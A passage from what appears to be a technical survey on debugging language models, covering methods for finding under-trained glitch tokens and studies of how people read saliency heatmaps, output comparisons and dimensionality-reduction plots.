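The overlap is far too large to be chance, but it doesn't prove that GPT-J can't write these tokens. The 510 also included 72 of the first 93 tokens in the vocabulary, which are ordinary digits, letters and punctuation marks. Real hidden states are not random directions, and the experiment also appears to have used GPT-J's input embeddings, but GPT-J uses a separate table to score its output.

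### From position to a numerical indicator

In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) replaced distance from the centre of the embedding space with measures based on how training affects a rare token's embeddings. The choice of measure depends on whether the model uses the same embedding table for input and output.

When a model has separate input and output embedding tables, Land and Bartolo use the length of the input embedding, ‖eᵢ‖, to look for untrained tokens. Training adjusts this embedding only when the token occurs in the text. Many developers also apply weight decay, which shrinks weights slightly at every step. If each step multiplied an embedding by 0.99997, for example, an absent token's embedding would have only 5% of its original length after 100,000 steps. Rumbelow and Watkins had guessed at length and rejected it, but it does pick out " SolidGoldMagikarp" in GPT-J.

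**Shared table.** Here they start from tokens that almost certainly never occurred, such as placeholders reserved for later use or bytes that valid text never contains. They average the output vectors of these tokens to get a reference u, and compute each token's cosine distance from it:

Cᵢ = 1 − (eᵢ·u) / (‖eᵢ‖ ‖u‖)

A small distance means the token's vector points in nearly the same direction as the unused tokens' vectors, which is expected if training has only ever lowered the token's score.

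These measures rank the tokens but give no natural cut-off. Land and Bartolo therefore test the most suspicious 2% of the vocabulary on the model itself, after excluding tokens that ordinary text can't produce or that contain only part of a character. They use three prompts:

- A device repeats its input exactly, with many examples that already contain the token.
- An assistant explains what a phrase means and begins by quoting it.
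- A text consists of the token repeated over and over.

All three prompts make the tested token very likely to come next if it is an ordinary token. Land and Bartolo record the highest probability the model gives the token across three generated positions and all three prompts, and confirm the token as under-trained if that probability is below 1%.

This procedure confirmed untrained tokens in all 24 models tested, from 6 in Jamba to 3,161 in Gemma 2B. These tokens usually made up between 0.1% and 1% of a model's vocabulary. The total across all models is 11,210, counting a token once for each model in which it fails.

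### Evidence for the cause

Several of these models use the same vocabulary but different training text, which makes them a useful natural experiment. Each row here comes from a test of about 1,000 candidates:

| Vocabulary | Model | Training text | Confirmed tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | GPT-2 XL | Closer to the tokenizer's | 67 |
| GPT-2 | Phi-2 | Further from it | 103 |
| GPT-2 | GPT-J | Further from it | 200 |
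| GPT-NeoX | GPT-NeoX 20B | Same dataset as the tokenizer | 10 |
| GPT-NeoX | OLMo v1.7 | Different dataset | 178 |

A mismatch between the two collections of text would produce this pattern, though the models also differ in other ways. " SolidGoldMagikarp" was a confirmed untrained token in GPT-J and Phi-2 but not in GPT-2.

Land and Bartolo were able to trace some tokens in StarCoder2, a family of models for code, to their source because its data is open. Several tokens came from a single file that repeated a long variable name, and others, in Swiss German, came from a list of Wordle solutions.

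The most direct check was on OLMo, because its developers could supply the number of times each token occurred in training. The indicators correlated strongly with these counts, for common tokens as well as rare ones. For this model, the internal measure, the training data and the repetition test were all consistent. Rumbelow and Watkins had started with only a list of suspicious tokens and the model's failure to handle them normally, and had to guess how the two were linked.

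### Where the method falls short

Land and Bartolo tested every eligible token in OLMo and confirmed 191 as under-trained. The top 2% contained just over 90% of them. A 2% cut-off may be much too low for other models. In Qwen1.5 32B, 2,450 of the 2,966 candidates failed the repetition test, so many more under-trained tokens probably ranked below the top 2%.

The length of an embedding vector also depends on the training settings. The first version of OLMo used no weight decay on its embeddings, so Land and Bartolo had to use output vectors instead. When a model uses the same table for its input and output embeddings, a person has to choose the reference tokens by hand. Land and Bartolo's research covers only vocabularies built by byte-pair encoding.

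The repetition test also misclassifies some tokens. A model with a strong bias towards English may translate a foreign token instead of repeating it. The repetitive prompts can also help a model copy a token that it would mishandle in ordinary use. The result depends on the model's ability too. Gemma 7B had 800 confirmed tokens, about a quarter as many as Gemma 2B, which has the same vocabulary.

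For closed models, Land and Bartolo could examine only behaviour. They gave each model a list of passwords that included suspicious tokens and asked it to reformat the list in Python without changing the passwords. OpenAI's models before GPT-4o mishandled many of these tokens, and Claude 2.1 mishandled some. None of Land and Bartolo's candidate tokens for Claude caused errors in the Claude 3 models, which seem to use a different tokenizer.

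### GlitchMiner searches by uncertainty

Wu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *GlitchMiner*, wanted a search that did not depend on a particular pattern in the embeddings. They ask the model to repeat a token t and measure the entropy H(t) of its next-token probabilities, which is high when the model is uncertain. Testing every token is slow, so they estimate the entropy of nearby tokens from one gradient:

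H(t) ≈ H(t₀) + ∇H(t₀)·(eₜ − eₜ₀)

The search takes the 32 nearest neighbours of the current token t₀, tests the eight with the highest estimated entropy, and continues from the one with the highest measured entropy. It counts a token as a glitch token if the model repeats it in none of three prompts.

This table shows how many of the first 2,000 tokens tested were glitch tokens:

| Model | Land and Bartolo's indicators | GlitchMiner |
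|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 186 | 532 |
| Mistral 7B | 130 | 302 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 935 | 1,164 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1,893 | 1,839 |
| Average of ten models | 886 | 980 |

GlitchMiner found more glitch tokens on average, but more than half of its advantage came from Llama 2 and Mistral 7B. After 1,000 tests on Llama 3.1, Land and Bartolo's method had found 664 glitch tokens and GlitchMiner 568. An older method that looks for clusters of glitch tokens in the embedding space found an average of 93 in 2,000 tests.

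Entropy is less informative about why a token fails than the length of its input embedding. A model may be uncertain because it hardly saw the token in training, or because the token is a word fragment such as "bsite" that rarely stands alone. Land and Bartolo's measures can miss tokens that fail, but a very short input embedding gives a developer a specific reason to check the training data. GlitchMiner also needs gradients, so it can't search a closed model.

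### Glitch tokens in models of 2025 and 2026

The open gpt-oss models of 2025 made it possible to examine a vocabulary closely related to those of OpenAI's closed models. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss* documentation, the vocabulary has 201,088 tokens and extends the one used for GPT-4o and o4-mini. Finke (2025), in *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data*, plotted a histogram of the lengths of its embeddings and reported that about 936 tokens formed a separate group with lengths around 2, while the longest embeddings exceeded 240. This group is roughly 0.5% of the vocabulary, although some of its tokens may be deliberate placeholders.

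However, not all the strange tokens had short embeddings. Phrases from Chinese gambling and adult websites and words in Abkhaz had some of the longest. When Finke asked GPT-5 to repeat the Abkhaz word for "population", it wrote a Malayalam word that apparently means "people". The model had evidently learned something about the meaning, so the token was probably under-trained rather than untrained. A reader of Finke's post cautioned that embedding length reflects several factors, and that the usual interpretation assumes separate tables and a particular form of weight decay.

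Miyashita (2026), in *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!*, examined the output table of gpt-oss-120B instead. The method finds the table's main directions using singular value decomposition, which is closely related to PCA, and scores tokens without running the model. It recovered a Chinese glitch token that users had already reported widely. Finding one known token is only weak evidence that the score would work as a general detector.

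*GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest recent test, which covered the full vocabularies of ten models, including Qwen3.8-27B, two Gemma 4 models and GLM-4.7-Flash. Between 11.9% and 19.5% of tokens failed. A token passed only if the model could repeat it, spell it and count its characters. Spelling and counting can be difficult even for tokens that appeared often in training. Because these criteria are stricter than those used in 2024, failure rates ten times higher don't mean that the problem has become ten times worse.

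Their repair replaces the faulty token with other tokens that spell the same string, leaving the model and the text unchanged. On average, 85.1% of the failing tokens then passed all three tests, so the original tokens were at least part of the problem in those cases. This doesn't prove that they were under-trained, since splitting any string into smaller pieces could make it easier to spell or count.

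Splitting a token at its last merge fixed only about 40% of failures in three of the models, so Tang and colleagues searched for the best replacement for each token. They also tested five models on answering questions, copying text and completing code with faulty tokens in the input. Replacing these tokens raised average accuracy from 45.2% to 67.8%, which suggests the failures matter beyond artificial repetition tests.

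Tang and colleagues also cite reports about GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5 as evidence that glitch tokens persist in current closed models. The GPT-6 report concerns endless repetition, which could have other causes. In *Opus 5 Glitch Text*, the prompt "see the below", followed by a dash, made Claude produce strange text, apparently because the model continued what looked like an unfinished prompt. Those words are among the most common in English, so under-trained tokens are a very unlikely cause.

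## What people conclude from heatmaps and projections

A heatmap or projection can be technically sound and still not help anyone debug a model. The picture may lack the information that would reveal the error, or the viewer may misread that information. The viewer may also already know about the error from the model's output. Each of these failures needs a different remedy, but an experiment that records only whether people found the bug won't show which one occurred.

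### Four bugs planted in image classifiers

*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* reports the most complete experiment on this question. Adebayo and colleagues planted four bugs in image classifiers and checked whether 15 saliency methods revealed them. They compared heatmaps using a visual similarity score that is 1 for identical images.

Researchers trained a network to tell birds from dogs, using pictures in which every bird was in front of a sky and every dog was in front of a bamboo forest. The network then classified 97% of pictures of empty sky or forest as the matching animal, bird for sky and dog for forest, so it had learned the background. The heatmaps highlighted the background, and their similarity to a reference map of it ranged from 0.78 to 0.98, depending on the method.

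These scores are a little inflated because each method was compared with its own heatmap of an empty background. Against a plain mask of the background, most methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, and two scored below 0.08. One of those two was VarGrad, which had scored 0.98 against its own heatmap.

**Wrong labels.** Researchers trained a network on pictures after swapping 10% of the labels. For each mislabelled picture, they compared this network's heatmap with one from a network trained on the correct label. The similarity was between 0.73 and 0.99 for all the heatmap methods, so the heatmaps gave little sign of the wrong label. This is probably because both networks relied on the animal, and a heatmap shows which parts of a picture a network used, not which label is correct. The same could happen with text. For example, in "I hate the movie", "hate" may be the brightest word whether the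 training label was right or wrong.

Guided backpropagation and similar methods produced nearly the same heatmap after researchers reset the weights in the network's upper layers, as in the earlier randomisation tests.

**Unfamiliar input.** When a network trained on handwritten digits was given pictures of clothes, its gradient heatmaps looked much like those from a network trained on clothes, with a similarity of 0.70. But the rank correlation between the two networks' pixel scores was only 0.001, a difference that a person comparing the heatmaps by eye could easily have missed.

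### Why people rejected the faulty models

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. Participants saw photographs of four dog breeds at a time, with the model's predictions and heatmaps. They rated whether they would recommend the model for sale, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely), and gave a reason. These are the median ratings for three of the five models:

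| Model | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Misleading background | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Wrong training labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

(SmoothGrad averages the gradient over several noisy copies of the picture.)

Participants clearly rejected the model trained on wrong labels, the model with a reset top layer and the model given unfamiliar breeds. They relied mainly on the wrong predictions, which anyone who recognised the breed could spot without a heatmap.

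The misleading background was the one bug the heatmaps showed well, and people were least sure what to do about it. With each type of heatmap, most participants said it did not highlight the part of the image they expected. Yet their ratings of the model varied widely, and some still recommended it. With integrated gradients, the median rating was the same as for the normal model. Many participants seem to have noticed the strange highlighting without concluding that it made the model unfit for sale.

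All participants saw both the predictions and the heatmaps, so the evidence that they relied on the predictions comes from the reasons they gave. A group that saw only the predictions would have shown whether the heatmaps changed any decisions.

The researchers also caution that the result may depend on the familiar task of recognising dog breeds. People might rely less on predictions when they have no expertise. That limits how far the result applies to language models, since a developer may have to check a translation into a language they can't read, and couldn't spot an error from the output alone.

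### Simulated users

People may ignore a heatmap because it contains nothing useful or because they failed to use what it shows. To separate these possibilities, Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, replaced the participants with a neural network and trained it to detect the bug from the information a person would see. If the network learns to do this, that information must contain enough to detect the bug.

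Chen and colleagues recreated the wrong-label bug with dog breeds. The simulated user detected it with over 95% accuracy from the photographs and predictions, but only 50% to 65% from the photographs and heatmaps, where guessing would give about 50%. They also inspected the heatmaps themselves and saw no obvious sign of the bug. The heatmaps therefore probably lacked the information needed to detect wrong labels, and people would have had little need for it anyway because the predictions revealed the bug.

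A low score is weaker evidence than a high one because the network may have failed to learn. The researchers tried several designs without success, which makes that explanation less likely. They couldn't recreate the misleading background because the original code wasn't available, so the simulation doesn't cover the bug that heatmaps revealed best.

Explanations did better in an experiment on tabular data. The models predicted people's incomes, and some had trained on data in which the average age replaced the real age of some high earners. The task was to identify those models. Each group of human participants had 20 people.

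| Information | Simulated user, 1 example | Simulated user, 1,000 examples | People, 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP scores | 63.2% | 100% | 67.4% |
| GAM scores | 64.8% | 100% | 64.4% |
| LIME scores | 55.2% | 75.9% | 48.0% |
| Predictions only | 57.5% | 67.3% | 40.7% |

(A GAM is a model simple enough to show directly how much each column of the table contributes.)

Answering from a single SHAP explanation was barely better than guessing, but 1,000 of them contained enough information for a perfect score. People who saw the 1,000 explanations as scatter plots got about two thirds of the answers right, so they missed much of that information. They had only 15 practice questions, far fewer than the simulated user, and more practice might have narrowed the gap. Chen and colleagues warn against treating a simulated user's accuracy as a forecast of human accuracy.

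Another of their experiments shows how people can misread a score. Participants saw a piece of furniture's height, length and price, with an "importance score" for each measurement, and had to say whether a longer item would cost more. They were right 69.4% of the time with LIME scores, 41.4% with SHAP scores and 48.6% with no scores.

In a pilot study, several participants assumed that a positive score for length meant that extra length would raise the price. That assumption is reasonable with LIME, which estimates how the output changes near the example, but it can be wrong with SHAP, which measures how much the present length contributes to the price. People can misread token heatmaps in the same way. A word can have a high score because its presence supported the output, but the score doesn't show what a different word would do.

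### Word length and other distractions

Highlighted text raises a further difficulty, because the viewer reads the words as well as the colours. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) tested whether people can judge the colours alone. They showed 50 crowdworkers 150 short sentences from English reviews, with each word in some shade of red, and presented the colours as explanations of a sentiment classifier. Participants rated how important one word in each sentence had been to the model, on a scale from 1 to 7.

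The colours were random and differed for each participant. This was sensible because the experiment studied how people read a heatmap, regardless of whether the heatmap is correct. If people read only the colour, a word's length or meaning should not affect their reading.

The researchers fitted a statistical model to about 7,400 ratings to separate the effect of the colour from other influences, including each person's tendency to rate high or low. Colour had by far the strongest effect, so people broadly understood the heatmaps. But other things changed the ratings of words with the same colour:

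- Longer words seemed more important, up to about eight letters, after which the effect declined. A longer word has a larger patch of colour.
- Words seemed less important in longer sentences.
- Words with strong positive or negative sentiment seemed more important.
- A word seemed less important if it ranked lower in its sentence by strength of colour.
- Ratings rose gradually over the 150 sentences.

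The effect of sentiment is probably the most worrying for debugging, because it suggests that participants partly rated what would have mattered to them if they had classified the sentence themselves. One participant gave a full stop highlighted in red only 3 out of 7 because they were unsure why it would matter. But classifiers sometimes do rely on punctuation, as in the hate-speech classifier that Pezeshkpour and colleagues studied. A viewer who dismisses the highlight can miss such a shortcut even when the heatmap is faithful.

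Schuff and colleagues repeated the study with 25 German speakers and a supposed fact-checking model, and again in English with 60 people and real integrated-gradients scores. Word length was the only property besides colour that mattered every time:

| Property | English, random colours | German, random colours | English, integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word length | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sentence length | Yes | Yes | No |
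| Order in the session | Yes | Yes | No |
| Rank of the colour in the sentence | Yes | No | Yes |
| Sentiment of the word | Yes | Not tested | No |
| Word frequency | No | No | Yes |
| Capital letters | No | Yes | No |

"No" means only that the study did not detect an effect. Capital letters may matter more in German, for instance, because every noun starts with one.

The researchers also tried replacing the colours with a small bar chart that had one bar per word. This removed the effect of word length, since every bar had the same width, but not the effect of rank. Another version adjusted the colours to compensate for the expected errors. It stopped ratings from drifting over the session but distorted the effect of word length in a new way. The bar chart is the simpler improvement. Nobody in these studies had to find a bug, so it is unclear how often such distortions would lead to a wrong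 diagnosis.

### Neighbouring words

Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023), in *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, used a similar design to test whether the colour of one word affects how people judge the next. They recruited 100 people to rate words in 150 Wikipedia sentences. Of these, 64 saw random colours and the other 36 saw colours showing SHAP scores from a fact-checking model. In both groups, word length, capital letters and the order in the session again affected the ratings.

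When the colours were random, a strong colour on "New" could make a moderately coloured "York" seem more important, because the two words form a phrase. A strong colour on an unrelated neighbour made the rated word seem less important by contrast.

With SHAP scores, the word to the right in the same phrase drew the rating of a pale word towards its own colour but pushed the rating of a moderately coloured word away. Jacovi and colleagues suspect that the results differed because the SHAP scores of neighbouring words depend on each other. It would therefore be hard to correct for neighbours with a single rule. The researchers describe their study as proof that such effects exist in one realistic setting and don't assume the effects are the same elsewhere.

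Heatmaps of language models often colour pieces of words, which belong together even more closely than "New" and "York". Participants in this study didn't rate such pieces, but developers have reason to be careful when reading their colours. Printing the scores next to the tokens would help. Developers can also delete a token and measure how the model's output changes, which doesn't depend on how anyone perceives a colour.

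### Real and imagined differences between outputs

A heatmap explains one output, but a developer who has changed a prompt needs to know how the outputs have changed in general. Comparing a few outputs by eye is unreliable because a language model's output is usually partly random, so even the same prompt can produce different text.

*What's the Difference?* (Hedderich, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents Spotlight, a tool for this problem. Spotlight collects many outputs from two prompts or two models and searches for sets of tokens that occur systematically more often in one group. The user gets a short list of these token patterns, then reads the texts with them in mind.

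In one demonstration, Llama 2 wrote stories about a doctor, first without a name and then with "Dr. Smith" added to the prompt. One of the patterns was "He, he", and a count confirmed the change. The doctor was male in 499 of the 500 new stories, compared with 132 of the 492 original stories that made the doctor's gender clear. In another demonstration, upgrading from GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-4o-mini produced a pattern that a developer would be unlikely to think of checking for, "breakfast, oatmeal", which occurred in 305 of the 500 new stories about "Dr. Li" and in none of the old ones.

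To test whether patterns help people, the researchers recruited 50 participants and analysed the answers of 47. In each of two tasks, participants saw two groups of ten short texts and described any general differences between them. In one task, the doctors' gender differed between the groups. In the other, about a harvest, the researchers had changed "corn" to "maize" and "beans" in one group. Participants saw a token pattern in one task but not the other.

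Without a pattern, fewer than 60% found the difference in gender and only 25% found the difference in crops. Patterns significantly raised the success rate in both tasks, especially for the crops. They also shortened the average time from 208 to 171 seconds for the doctors and from 301 to 207 seconds for the harvest.

Some of this benefit came from information that participants couldn't have found by reading, because the tool had compared 100 texts per group and they saw only ten. This is a realistic test of how a developer would use the tool, but it doesn't show that the tool helps people read the same texts more accurately.

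The patterns did much less to prevent false conclusions. In the harvest task, 54% of participants without a pattern reported differences that were not systematic, such as machinery or farm size, compared with 43% of those with a pattern. The difference is about three people and could easily be due to chance.

Hedderich and colleagues suggest that participants kept looking because nobody had told them that the patterns covered all the significant differences. They propose stating this in a future version. That might reduce false findings, but it would be risky because the tool also misses real differences. In a test with known answers, it did not detect a rise in the share of male doctors from 50% to 60%, though it detected larger rises. A developer could instead check any suspected difference by counting how often it appears in a new set of outputs.

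### Clusters and distances in published projections

There is less direct evidence about how people read projections. In *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains*, Cashman, Keller and colleagues (2025) examined what researchers wrote about their own plots. They sampled recent papers in biology, chemistry, physics and business that had more than five citations, excluded those without a plot and some from the wrong field, and read 71 closely.

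| What the authors interpreted | Share of the 71 papers |
|---|---|
| Several clusters | 65% |
| Patterns across the whole plot, such as the meaning of an axis | 48% |
| The relationship to another variable, usually shown by colour | 41% |
| One cluster | 32% |
| A single point | 13% |
| A few points compared with each other | 11% |
| Outliers | 7% |

Comparing several clusters was the most common task and one of the easiest to get wrong. Bergam and colleagues showed that the gaps on a t-SNE plot do not indicate real distances. Cashman and colleagues report that authors commonly interpreted those gaps anyway. They also found that PCA was widely used to identify clusters, a task for which they consider t-SNE and UMAP more suitable.

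The review doesn't count either mistake, so nobody can calculate an error rate from it. The 65% includes legitimate comparisons, so it isn't an error rate. PCA was by far the most common method in the sample, and distances on a PCA plot can be informative if the two axes capture most of the variance.

It's also debatable whether using PCA to look for clusters is always a mistake, since t-SNE and UMAP can exaggerate weak clusters. Cashman and colleagues themselves recommend that designers of visual tools use linear methods such as PCA more often, partly because they are easier to interpret.

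The clearest example of misreading distances is a study of mouse brains that used a neural network to project images of brain activity onto a plane, then compared how widely the points in each group spread around the group's centre. The network could have stretched some regions and compressed others, so the spread on the plane might not match the spread in the original data. Other papers labelled the axes of t-SNE or UMAP plots as though each direction had a meaning, or ran statistical tests on the projected points.

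In many papers, researchers used a projection to confirm what they already expected. In one, they measured honey samples with an electronic "tongue" and took the separate clusters on a PCA plot as evidence that the device could identify the source flower. The plot is a reasonable first look, but Cashman and colleagues recommend training a classifier for this kind of question, since a classifier can use all the measurements.

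The choice of projection also matters, as a study of turmeric plants shows. PCA did not clearly separate three species, and the published study does not include that plot. A method that uses the species labels then separated all three. Because this method looks for directions that divide the labelled groups, the separation is weaker evidence than the same result from PCA would have been, unless it also holds for new plants.

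Papers also often omitted settings such as t-SNE's perplexity, usually because the authors had kept the default. Readers therefore cannot tell whether someone tried several settings and published the plot that best fitted the hypothesis.

The review covered only 71 papers and excluded computer science, so it can't establish how often people misread plots of language models. Similar mistakes do occur in language model research, such as when a paper on reasoning in hidden states drew conclusions from the size of a t-SNE cluster. The review also records what authors concluded, not whether they were correct, so some of the distances they described may have been real.
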